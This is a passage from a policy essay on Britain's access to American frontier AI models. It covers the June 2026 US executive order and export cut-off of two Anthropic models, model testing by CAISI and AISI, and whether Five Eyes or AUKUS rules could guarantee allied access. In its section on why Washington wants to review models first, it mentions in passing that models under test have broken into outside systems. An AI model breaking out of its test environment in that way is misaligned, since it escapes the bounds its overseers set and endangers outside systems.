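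The most ambitious British model is Lumen Sovereign, a private project with public help. In June 2026 Cosine, a London start-up, announced a coalition with BAE Systems, BT, HSBC, Lloyds and other large institutions to design it. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) calls it Britain's first fully sovereign frontier AI. Customers in defence, finance and other regulated industries could run it on their own machines with no outside connection. The partners signed memoranda on uses, security and governance, but the announcement includes no commitment to buy.

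Calling Cosine's model "frontier" is generous. Cosine has 500,000 hours of chip time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. The fleet in Leicht's plan would provide that much in about ten minutes. The company had about 30 employees and had raised $15 million, according to press coverage collected in Cosine's *Newsroom*. It is also unclear how much of the model will be new. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reported that Cosine would not adapt an existing open-source model. But Cosine describes enlarging a "known-good" design, continuing its training and then recovering its ability to follow instructions, which sounds like work on an existing model.

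Cosine first aimed to finish its model by late 2026, but by November it was promising two versions, with a trillion and 200 billion weights, from the first quarter of 2027 (*Sovereign AI you control*). Nobody outside the company has tested the model, so it is not yet a fallback. Its backers want much more public money. In September they and other executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*), around a twentieth of what Leicht estimates a frontier attempt would cost.

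### Whether a lagging model is any use

Leicht argues against a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier, because its models would be too weak if Washington withheld the best ones and unnecessary if it didn't. Merchant poses the same dilemma for Australia. Leicht adds that withholding the best models would push the follower further back, because it could no longer study or distil them while the leaders used their own coding agents to speed up their research.

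Ward-Jackson and McBride answer that a fallback only has to "keep the lights on in a crisis". As with Merchant's version of the dilemma, their reply seems right for most public services but wrong for cyber defence. Leicht partly agrees with them. He thinks followers slightly weaken American developers' bargaining position and give secure access where frontier capability is not needed, and he would encourage them if ordinary economic policy could do it.

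The dilemma also leaves out short or partial refusals. The June cut-off was both short and partial, and Anthropic's customers could go back to an older model. Even the quick Thomson Reuters team would have needed three months to produce a replacement. A weaker model already installed, and software that could switch to it the same day, would have helped in June. The £5.1 million of contracts with Arondite and Doubleword are aimed at this. A national model, or a latent capacity to build one, would matter more in a refusal that lasted for years.

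If the United States refused Britain access to its models for long, it would probably withhold chips as well. Cosine advertises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", but Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia processors. Chips Britain already owns would keep working after an export ban, which is an advantage over an API account. But they would wear out and become outdated, and Britain would need Washington's approval to replace them.

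## The American case for deciding allied access case by case

Britain cannot secure American models or chips without Washington's consent, and the Trump administration has reasons for not promising them in advance. It has published no general policy on which allies may use the best American models, but its position can be inferred from an executive order, officials' explanations to reporters, and its actions. Roughly, the American government examines a dangerous new model first, American defenders use it next, and allies get it when the administration decides they should.

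### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about protecting American computer networks. Trump gave the armed forces and civilian agencies 30 days to prioritise defending their systems. He told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. He also ordered a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute patches.

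The order's access rules apply to "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set through a classified testing process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether a model it is building would qualify. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

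Trump's order does not mention allies. Nothing in it restricts the term "trusted partner" to Americans, so a British bank or AISI could qualify, although every example of critical infrastructure in the order is American. Britain might therefore not need a new order. Washington could accept an agreed list of British organisations as trusted partners, or promise that its preview would never delay them by more than 30 days. But the order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the American government, so Britain would need some other document to hold Washington to either commitment.

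Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. There is a good reason to classify the threshold, since publishing it would show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous. But an ally can hardly negotiate over a threshold it has not seen. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's published law, under which its AI Office can demand access to models. Washington could solve the problem for Britain by showing the threshold to British officials with the right clearances.

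Taking part is voluntary, and Trump's order expressly does not authorise a licensing system, but it leaves departments' existing powers unchanged. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. RUSI commented that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

### Why Washington wants to go first

In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until after an American review. According to Mint, citing Politico, a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and was doing this "because they're American companies". The official said it did the same with every new frontier model.

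The United States has serious security reasons to decide allied access case by case. A few weeks' head start with a model that finds software flaws lets defenders patch their systems before attackers have the same tool. Each additional organisation with access is another that a hostile state could penetrate. Testing is also risky, because models under test have broken into outside systems. An American official could reasonably think that a month's delay would do an ally little harm compared with the damage a leak could do to the United States.

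But this is a much better argument for delaying a British bank than for delaying AISI, whose job is to find weaknesses that the developer can fix before release. Keeping AISI out would also do little to prevent theft from the developers themselves. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Guardian interview in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

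The official's claim about "every" model is also doubtful. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Americans may have finished their own review by then.

The companies are American, which supports Washington's claim to decide who gets access, and Britain can say little against that claim. But it has no bearing on whether a delay makes anyone safer. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes a White House that now values allies for how they help America win the AI race, and concludes that allies should expect Washington to trust them "only in some cases".

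Politics may have mattered too, although no official gave it as a reason. In the week the request became public, Andy Burnham argued at the United Nations for AISI to have a leading role in AI regulation and safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme". An administration with that view will be less keen to give early access to a testing body whose government wants it to have a leading role in regulation.

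I think the best argument for deciding case by case is that nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do, though officials have not made this argument publicly. If Washington guaranteed Britain access parity, it would be promising to share something that does not exist yet and might turn out to be a weapon. Britain would also be asking for more certainty than American companies have. In June government concerns forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, Axios reported.

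### The wish to sell American AI abroad

The same administration wants other countries to use American AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning everything from chips to models and applications. That month he also issued an AI Action Plan of nearly a hundred federal actions, some of them on international diplomacy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025).

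Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* explains why this might serve American interests. After the Cold War, the United States relaxed many controls on technology exports, and its software, cloud services and chips spread around the world. American companies grew, American standards spread, and foreign economies came to depend on American systems. An ally that builds its public services on American models would depend on them in the same way, making it hard for a competitor to win over.

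Washington can do both of these things if it sells most models freely and briefly holds back the few that are dangerous. But buyers cannot tell in advance which models it will treat as dangerous. One of the two models in the June directive, Fable 5, was a general-purpose product that Anthropic had released three days earlier. A country that bought a complete American system would have to accept that risk for every later upgrade. Lawfare argues that American offers to help countries build "sovereign" AI might look like a reasonable compromise in calmer times, but are less attractive amid tariff disputes and tension within alliances.

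### What the Genesis Mission offers allies

The United States also prefers separate deals for access to government supercomputers. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy runs it, using the supercomputers at its national laboratories. Outside organisations can join through cooperative research and development agreements, an established type of contract that covers matters such as security and ownership of the results. For other countries, the order directs the president's science adviser to "identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration", as quoted in NEI Magazine's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive*.

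Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, complains that this left Australia and Britain with almost nothing. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sofi argues that only machines on this scale can train some of the military AI that Pillar II is meant to produce, such as models that interpret sonar and recommend which weapon to use. Pillar II gives the allies no access to these machines, because its designers never intended it to cover the department.

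He would offer AUKUS governments the same kind of agreement that American companies get. Officials would approve work on agreed defence priorities in advance, review more exploratory research case by case, and notify Congress of very large allocations. He admits there are obstacles. The United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, and allies might doubt that their secret data would remain theirs once they had used it on American machines.

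Part of his complaint is now out of date, because Japan became the first foreign partner in Genesis in June 2026. Each government committed $500 million, and researchers in the partnership can use the department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku, according to Jamison (2026), in *DOE, Japan Launch $1B Partnership Under Genesis Mission*. Under the signed statement, researchers from each country are to have the same permissions in the other as domestic researchers, as FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* reported. This is a form of access parity, but it covers scientific research, not the use of commercial models.

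Japan belongs to neither Five Eyes nor AUKUS, but it joined Genesis through a bilateral deal that included funding and grew out of a Technology Prosperity Deal like Britain's. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, expected to announce more partners in 2026 and said they would be strong allies that share American values. Britain should meet that test easily. Britain and the United States were due to sign agreements in September combining their expertise in AI, computing and fusion energy, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). Japan's partnership also covers fusion but is much broader.

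### Whether the Americans can review models quickly

An ally loses little by waiting two weeks for an American review, but if the review takes several months, the ally may receive a model that is already out of date. The American position therefore depends partly on whether the government can test models promptly, and its civilian testing centre, now called CAISI, is in poor shape.

Besides having a small budget, CAISI has struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the head of its parent institute was still filling in, and that CAISI's staff were informally reporting to the White House. CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, which officials told it to do while they implemented the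 June order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Defenders of the administration can fairly point out that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The NSA also has a key role in the new programme and wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The bill to put the centre on a legal footing would double its funding to $20 million, and its sponsor thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A White House official said the administration was moving senior staff closer to its own decision-makers because coordination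 with the Commerce Department had been poor, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Nobody has published how long the reviews take, but the June episode suggests that testing is not the slow part. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the directive took it offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI's findings apparently had little effect, because the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. A bigger testing budget would not make such decisions faster or easier for an ally to predict.

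Britain could offer to help with the review instead of waiting for it to finish. Transformer notes that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's June models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The comparison may be unfair, as the American centre could have given the companies findings that they did not publish. If British testers worked during the American preview, Washington would still get the first look at the models and would also have a second assessment of them. In October the administration decided to let AISI resume testing unreleased models, which suggests that it can accept something like this, although it has not explained the change.

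### Whether withholding drives allies away

RUSI argues that American restrictions encourage other countries to develop their own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Its examples include a Latin American model that Chile's president announced in February 2026 and Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei markets another Chinese model, DeepSeek, to customers in Africa and Latin America. For Europe, RUSI cites a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and the British coalition behind Lumen Sovereign.

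These examples do not show that the June cut-off changed anyone's plans. The Latin American model came months earlier, and the British coalition had presumably been in preparation for some time. A language model for a region that the big developers serve poorly would make sense even if Washington restricted nothing. RUSI is probably right that a cut-off strengthens the case for such projects, but that is a smaller effect than changing plans.

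The American reply is that allies have no better alternative. In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. A day after Washington lifted the controls, the Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. Washington can also say that it never meant to cut allies off. The Australian article *Australia just learned an old lesson from the AI age*, published in The Strategist, accepts this and blames the wording of the directive.

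The American reply is mostly right for Britain, at least for now, because Britain has no comparable model and good reason to keep Chinese ones away from sensitive work. But a dependent country can still hedge. An executive at Cohere, the Canadian developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could and to "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative, so he has an interest in saying so, but his description also fits Britain's small contracts for open-weight models.

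British negotiators would therefore do better to explain what Washington loses when an ally holds back from using American AI than to threaten to leave. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* suggests that Australia remind Washington that frontier AI helps allies protect their critical infrastructure and pay for their own defence. A British government that expected another cut-off would be slower to use American models in its power grid or armed forces, leaving the United States with a weaker ally.

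## Whether Five Eyes rules could cover AI models

Since 1946, Britain and the United States have promised to give each other all the signals intelligence they collect by intercepting and analysing foreign communications, apart from agreed exceptions. Washington therefore does not decide case by case what Britain may have. The agreement has a weaker rule for the means of producing intelligence, which include AI models. If the stronger rule applied to them, Britain would get new American models by default, and Washington would have to justify holding one back.

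### What the two governments promised

Britain and the United States signed the UKUSA Agreement on 5 March 1946, and its main clauses hardly changed over the next ten years. They appear both in the draft that negotiators approved on 1 November 1945 (NSA, *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement*, 1945) and in a revision that representatives of the NSA and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, informally agreed in October 1956 (NSA, *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement*, 1955).

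In the broadest promise, each side agreed to give the other what the drafters called products, meaning the results of six kinds of work on foreign communications: collecting messages, obtaining documents and equipment, studying patterns of traffic, breaking codes, decrypting and translating, and learning how foreign communications organisations worked. The 1956 wording made this exchange "unrestricted on all work undertaken". One side could exclude something only if the other agreed, and both meant to keep exceptions to the "absolute minimum".

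Under an appendix, each agency would hand over raw intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". It would also tell the other about its priorities and facilities, including those it was still planning. GCHQ could therefore receive material without first knowing that the NSA had it.

A separate clause covered methods and techniques, such as a new way of breaking a cipher. Sharing was again the norm, but either side could withhold a method "when its special interests so require" without the other's consent. It only had to notify the other and describe the method in what it judged to be enough detail to convey its significance. The negotiators separated products from methods on purpose. According to meeting papers in NSA (1945), they took the wording on withholding from Captain Wenger, an American naval officer, who had suggested it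 three days earlier.

Each government also needed the other's agreement before working with a third party on communications intelligence, and had to share the results. Commonwealth countries did not count as third parties. Neither government could give intelligence to anyone who would "exploit it for commercial purposes" unless the other consented in that instance.

The agreement does not provide for a court, an arbitrator or a penalty. Either government can end it at any time by giving notice, if it thinks that would best serve its interests. For most of the agreement's life, the public could not have complained about a breach because it could not read the text until 25 June 2010, the opening date given in the National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946).

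Habit, shared staff and mutual need have held the arrangement together instead. The 1956 revision provided for senior liaison officers in both countries, other specialists as needed, and exclusive communications links between the agencies. The heads of the NSA and GCHQ would settle technical questions by writing to each other directly, a process the negotiators did not want to "over-formalise". An agency that stopped sharing would soon lose the other's intercepts. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* credits "decades of trust and teamwork" for the partnership's strength, although Washington has sometimes suspended sharing with an ally or threatened to.

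### How a model differs from intelligence

GCHQ keeps what it learns from an NSA report, but it can use an American model to produce findings only while it has access. Of the categories in the 1946 agreement, a model comes closest to a method, which either side can withhold without the other's consent. Even if the two governments applied the agreement to AI word for word, the United States could refuse Britain its best model without breaching it.

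Washington would, however, have to tell Britain when it was withholding something. That would help Britain check whether it was getting access parity, though Washington would decide how much detail to give.

Britain probably benefits from American models already, even without access to them. If the NSA uses a model to translate an intercepted message, the translation is a product, and the duty to share it does not depend on how the NSA made it. That duty covers only intelligence about foreign communications. It would not help a ministry that wanted to use the same model to draft letters, or a bank that wanted to check its own software for flaws.

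Another difference is that frontier models belong to companies, whereas the NSA can promise its intercepts to GCHQ because its own staff collected them. The US government can promise not to block a sale, or can buy access on an ally's behalf, but it cannot simply hand over a company's product. The 1956 revision addressed a smaller version of this problem. It allowed a device to pass between the agencies as a gift, loan, sale or rental, or by "rendering available", which is roughly what an API does. It added that if one agency could use a technique without paying royalties, the other might still have to pay them. By the same logic, an NSA contract with an AI developer would not give GCHQ access, and Britain would need its own contract.

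American intelligence agencies had early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff were working with the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. The June 2026 directive then banned all foreign nationals from using the two models, as The Straits Times' *AI can outpace cybersecurity norms ‘in months’* reported, with no reported exception for Five Eyes partners.

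Five Eyes rules would also fit badly with the way people use models. They exist to keep secrets among a small number of cleared officials, whereas a model is worth most to a country when many people use it. If the two governments applied the ban on commercial use to models, a British bank would need American consent before it could use one, which is the problem an access agreement is supposed to solve. Smaller firms would find it even harder to get help, because few of them employ anyone with a security clearance. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre said that small and medium-sized businesses that had invested too little in cyber defence would be "like sitting ducks", according to Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*.

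The ban on passing material to third parties would also be harder to keep for a model. An official can read a report and keep it secret, but a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers. On 8 September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American developers on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). To promise that American models would not leak this way, Britain would have to supervise its customers as well as its civil servants. The ban in the 1946 agreement bound both governments, and Washington is unlikely to accept an equivalent for AI because it would then need British consent before selling a model to anyone else.

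Intelligence and models both lose value with time. An intercepted order to move troops may be worthless within a day, while knowledge of how a foreign navy organises its communications may stay useful for years. A new cyber model is most valuable before attackers have anything similar, and a general-purpose model falls behind the frontier within months. Britain would therefore benefit from copying the Five Eyes duty to share continuously and without request, because an agreement that listed particular models would soon guarantee access only to old ones.

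Mutual need would be the hardest feature of Five Eyes to reproduce. The technical arrangements under UKUSA were meant to get the "maximum advantage" from both countries' staff and facilities, and each government knew it would lose something if the exchange stopped. Britain has no frontier models to exchange, but it can offer the work of AISI, which found several vulnerabilities in American models, and secret intelligence about what hostile states can do. Both are useful to Washington, though the United States could replace much of the testing by spending more on its own.

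Britain could try to make up the difference by threatening intelligence cooperation if the United States refused to share models. That would be a poor bargain, because Britain depends on the intelligence partnership at least as much as the Americans do. The threat would also be hard to believe, for the reason Merchant gives in Australia's case.

### What could carry over

The Five Eyes arrangements for handling secrets would be the easiest to apply to AI models. GCHQ already has vetted staff, secure networks and long experience of protecting American material. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) gave both governments a shared basis for their own rules but let the wording vary to suit different departments. The governments could write something similar for a restricted cyber model, covering who may use it, on which machines, what logs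 the operators keep and who may see the results. The most sensitive work would probably need a copy of the model on an isolated British network.

These advantages suggest that GCHQ would be the first British user, followed by the armed forces. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British companies, so it could pass on what a model found even if the companies could not use the model themselves. For example, it could warn a bank about a flaw in its software so that the bank could fix it. The wider economy would get some of the benefit of a restricted model this way, but it would not benefit from an ordinary model unless companies could use it directly.

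The agreement itself would not be difficult to change. In 1955 Britain and the United States allowed the heads of the NSA and GCHQ to alter several appendices by mutual consent, as long as they kept to the spirit of existing policy. The two countries could also act before the other members, as they did when the partnership began. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA. The agencies could probably arrange to share AI tools for intelligence work on their own authority. Access for hospitals and businesses would need a decision by ministers, because it lies far outside the agreement's subject, communications intelligence.

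Extending the rules to AI models would also need a decision that bound the whole American government. Under UKUSA, all dealings on communications intelligence go through one board on each side, so each government knows whom to ask. In AI, the NSA decides which models count as dangerous under Trump's June order, the Commerce Department controls exports, and the White House can ask developers to hold a model back. A promise from the NSA alone would not have stopped the June directive. In 1956, negotiators reworded UKUSA's opening paragraph to commit the United States and the United Kingdom "as a whole", rather than only the organisations on the two boards. Britain would want the same commitment for AI.

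### What Five Eyes governments have said about AI

On 22 June 2026, while the American directive was still in force, the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies jointly warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," and urged business leaders to limit outside connections to their systems, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, control who can log in to critical systems and rehearse their response to a breach.

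They also told organisations to use AI for defence, because attackers were already using it. But the statement contains no commitment to give anyone access to models, and at the time two of the most capable models were unavailable even to Americans. Its passage on sharing covers information about cyber threats, which the five agencies have always exchanged. Most notably for the question of access, the NSA signed the statement alongside partners whose citizens the directive had just shut out.

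At the G7 summit in France a few days earlier, European leaders had called on the United States to share the latest models. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides that their citizens and companies could use the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

The Five Eyes governments first addressed access together in August, when their home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney. Their joint text, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security". An American minister therefore accepted in writing that access to models was a shared concern of the alliance.

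The promise is still weak. The ministers promised to "deepen collaboration with industry" and mentioned access as one part of that, so a government that held more meetings with developers could claim to have kept the promise. They did not say who would get access, which could mean security agencies, banks or both. They set no deadline for "timely" and did not promise that allies would get a model at the same time as Americans. Interior and security ministers also do not control American exports of models, which the Commerce Department regulates.

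The ministers promised even less on scrutiny. They "discussed" which characteristics of a model might call for more government attention and compared lessons from each country's AI emergency exercises, but announced no common threshold or joint review. The discussion may still matter, because the NSA's threshold for dangerous models is classified and Five Eyes is the obvious place for Washington to explain it to its allies.

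Within weeks, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until the Americans had finished their own review. This did not clearly break the Sydney commitment, since access after a short American review might still be "timely", and a British minister would have had little basis in the text for a complaint.

### A Five Eyes workstream on AI security

Merchant suggests that the Five Eyes testing institutes work together on AI security. This would require less from Washington than granting a right to use models, and it suits the partnership better than any other proposal in this debate. Testers would exchange findings, which governments own and can share, instead of a company's product. Only cleared staff would take part. Every member could contribute, because classified tests draw on secret intelligence about adversaries, which all five collect.

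If the five governments ran such a workstream on UKUSA lines, they would agree on the dangers to test for, divide the tests by expertise, and share all results unless a member gave notice that it was withholding something. American officials would get more testers while their own civilian centre is short of money and leadership. British officials would learn about dangerous abilities early enough to warn hospitals and utilities, even if no British organisation could use the model yet.

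Developers would still have to cooperate under a Five Eyes arrangement, because their contracts can limit what testing institutes share. They would need to agree in advance that testers from all five governments could see one another's results. Some may refuse, because every extra government that handles confidential details of an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. Washington has the same worry and might prefer to work with Britain alone. Britain could prefer this too, since it has by far the strongest institute among the allies and would give Australia, Canada and New Zealand more than it received from them.

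A workstream would not entitle Britain to use any model, but it might make Washington quicker to grant access. If British staff had helped to test a model and fix its weaknesses, American officials would have one less reason to keep it from a British bank. This would require the White House to let allied testers in during its own review instead of after it. Its October decision to let AISI test unreleased models again did not necessarily go that far.

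## What AUKUS Pillar II has opened and produced

Pillar II of AUKUS is in one way a better match for frontier AI than Five Eyes, because its members share technology as well as information, and AI is one of its subjects. Supporters can point to a law that lets approved defence firms in the three countries trade without licences, and to a series of joint AI trials. The law is evidence of how far Washington will relax its controls for Britain. The trials are better evidence of what Britain receives, since a firm with permission to export a model may not want to sell it.

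### How the licence exemption works

An American firm normally needs a licence from the State Department before it can send a foreign customer a weapon, a part for one, or the technical information for making it. The department lists these items in the United States Munitions List and controls them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The controls still apply abroad, so a British company that builds an American component into its own product needs American permission to sell that product to a fourth country.

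In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Britain and Australia from licensing, provided that both had export controls comparable to America's and gave American exporters a similar exemption. State declined to certify either country on 19 April 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS and DDTC take steps to update US export controls*. By late August it had decided that their controls were close enough to America's (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, *Major Export Controls Revisions and the AUKUS Trilateral Security Partnership*, 2024). The exemption began on 1 September 2024, as did a British open general licence that lets British exporters send most defence items to the other two countries without applying each time.

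This took a little over eight months from the act of Congress, even though all three governments wanted it to succeed. An equivalent for AI models might take as long, and by then developers would probably have replaced the models that prompted it.

State published its final version on 30 December 2025, in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). A transfer needs no licence if it meets these conditions:

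- Both sides are eligible. American firms qualify by registering with State, and national government departments in all three countries qualify automatically. A British or Australian company has to enrol as an "Authorized User", which means accepting State's compliance terms and passing a vetting process that the governments run together.
- The item stays within the three countries. In 2025 State added a separate exemption for equipment that supports their armed forces elsewhere.
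- The transfer falls below the value at which American law requires notice to Congress, and does not involve making major military equipment abroad.
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled by December 2025. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in June 2026, David Nockels, who runs Pillar II for Australia, counted about 620 from his country. If the two counts are comparable, few British organisations have enrolled.

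The excluded list covers most missile technology, the F-22 fighter, design and manufacturing know-how for crewed submarines, and much classified electronic warfare equipment. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia and found that about 18% involved items on the list. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, so the list delays a firm by a couple of weeks when the department is willing to export the item.

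No entry on the list of excluded technologies mentions AI. Before the exemption began, the State Department also removed two obstacles to sharing military AI, according to its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). It dropped a proposed exclusion for source code and took drone flight-control systems out of the missile-technology exclusion. Approved firms can therefore probably share a model that helps a drone recognise vehicles without a licence. However, most exclusions also cover technical data "directly related" to the excluded equipment, so a classified model for running a classified jammer would probably still need a licence.

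Intelligence equipment gets similar treatment. After consulting the Department of Defense, State excluded some classified equipment for intercepting signals because the technology for feeding NSA data into it needed case-by-case review. State wanted this review even though Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence under the UKUSA Agreement since 1946.

Some companies argued that if British controls are as good as American ones, a British licence should be enough to send an item on to a fourth country. State refused, replying that comparable controls ensure that each country protects technology from illicit transfer, whereas a decision to authorise an export involves a nation's own security and foreign policy interests. This matters for Merchant's proposal to treat an ally as inside the American export perimeter for AI, because it suggests that Washington can trust Britain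 entirely and still want to make export decisions itself.

### Why it would not have stopped the June 2026 directive

A commercial AI model is not a defence article, and the AUKUS exemption removes only ITAR licences. The Commerce Department regulates products with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. State told one exporter in 2025 that the exemption "does not relieve exporters of the obligation" to meet other agencies' requirements. When Commerce barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, enrolment as an Authorized User therefore did not help British firms.

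Commerce also made a concession, which looks more useful. On 19 April 2024, the day State declined to certify Britain, Commerce removed almost all its controls on exports to Britain and Australia, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Eliminates Almost All EAR Controls for Australia and the United Kingdom* (2024). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Streamlines Export Controls for Transfers to and Among Australia* (2024) describes the result as nearly the same treatment Canada gets. A few exports to Britain still need a licence, including surveillance devices and most firearms.

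This did not help either, because Commerce relaxed only one of its two kinds of control. Most controls depend on the item. Commerce lists sensitive products with a reason for controlling each, such as national security or regional stability, and the reason and the destination together determine whether an exporter needs a licence. In 2024 Commerce removed nearly all of these reasons for Britain. The other controls depend on who will use an item and for what. They can apply to any product going to any country, including Britain, if it might end up with a banned company or in a chemical weapons programme. Akin Gump notes that Commerce left these "catch-all" controls unchanged.

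The June directive was a catch-all control. Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared such services could use the models, Reuters reported.

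The military-intelligence rule does not name Britain, but Commerce used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, a step that Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found the choice of rule odd. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked what the factual basis was for the alleged risk, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the emerging-technology statute requires. Their questions suggest that Britain might have had a legal argument against the directive, though one based on Commerce's powers rather than on AUKUS.

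Canada's experience is the best evidence that the 2024 easing gave no protection. Canada has long had the treatment that Britain received in 2024, but the directive shut Canadians out too. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Neither country had any special claim to the models while the controls were in force. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew them on 30 June.

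Commerce also changed its view of what counts as an export. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using software on a remote server was not an export if no source code or technology was transferred. Under that view, a British bank that sent questions to an Anthropic model needed no exemption, because Anthropic was exporting nothing. The June letter treated API access as requiring a licence. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubt it has that authority now.

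If Britain negotiated an exemption for AI models, it would have to cover API access as well as copies of the weights. It would also have to restrict Commerce's use of "is informed" letters. That restriction would be much harder to win, because Commerce keeps the power to send them for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the ordinary rules, such as a new model with alarming abilities. A more modest agreement might let Commerce send the letter but exempt vetted British users from it. In late June Commerce did something similar for "certain trusted partners" of Anthropic, but the partners Anthropic announced were American organisations.

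Moving dangerous models onto the Munitions List would put them under the State Department, which administers the AUKUS exemption, but it would not solve the problem for Britain. A general-purpose model would probably fall in Category XXI, which covers articles that fit no other category. State excludes everything in that category from the exemption unless its written decision on the article specifically allows it. Britain could ask Washington to promise in advance that any such decision about an AI model would allow the exemption. This would be a smaller request than a new exemption, but it would help only if Washington began to treat models as weapons.

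### The National Technology and Industrial Base

Britain is also part of the National Technology and Industrial Base, the American legal term for the people and organisations whose defence and dual-use research, production and information technology work the United States relies on. It originally covered the United States and Canada. In late 2016 Congress added Britain and Australia, and told the Department of Defense to reduce the barriers between the four countries' industries. New Zealand joined later.

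Britain has gained a little from this. According to a United States Studies Centre paper on British membership, Washington exempted Britain from certain foreign investment reviews. It also stopped requiring a lengthy additional review before some British-owned firms in America could see particularly sensitive information. Both concessions help British companies do business in the United States, but neither gives users in Britain a right to American products.

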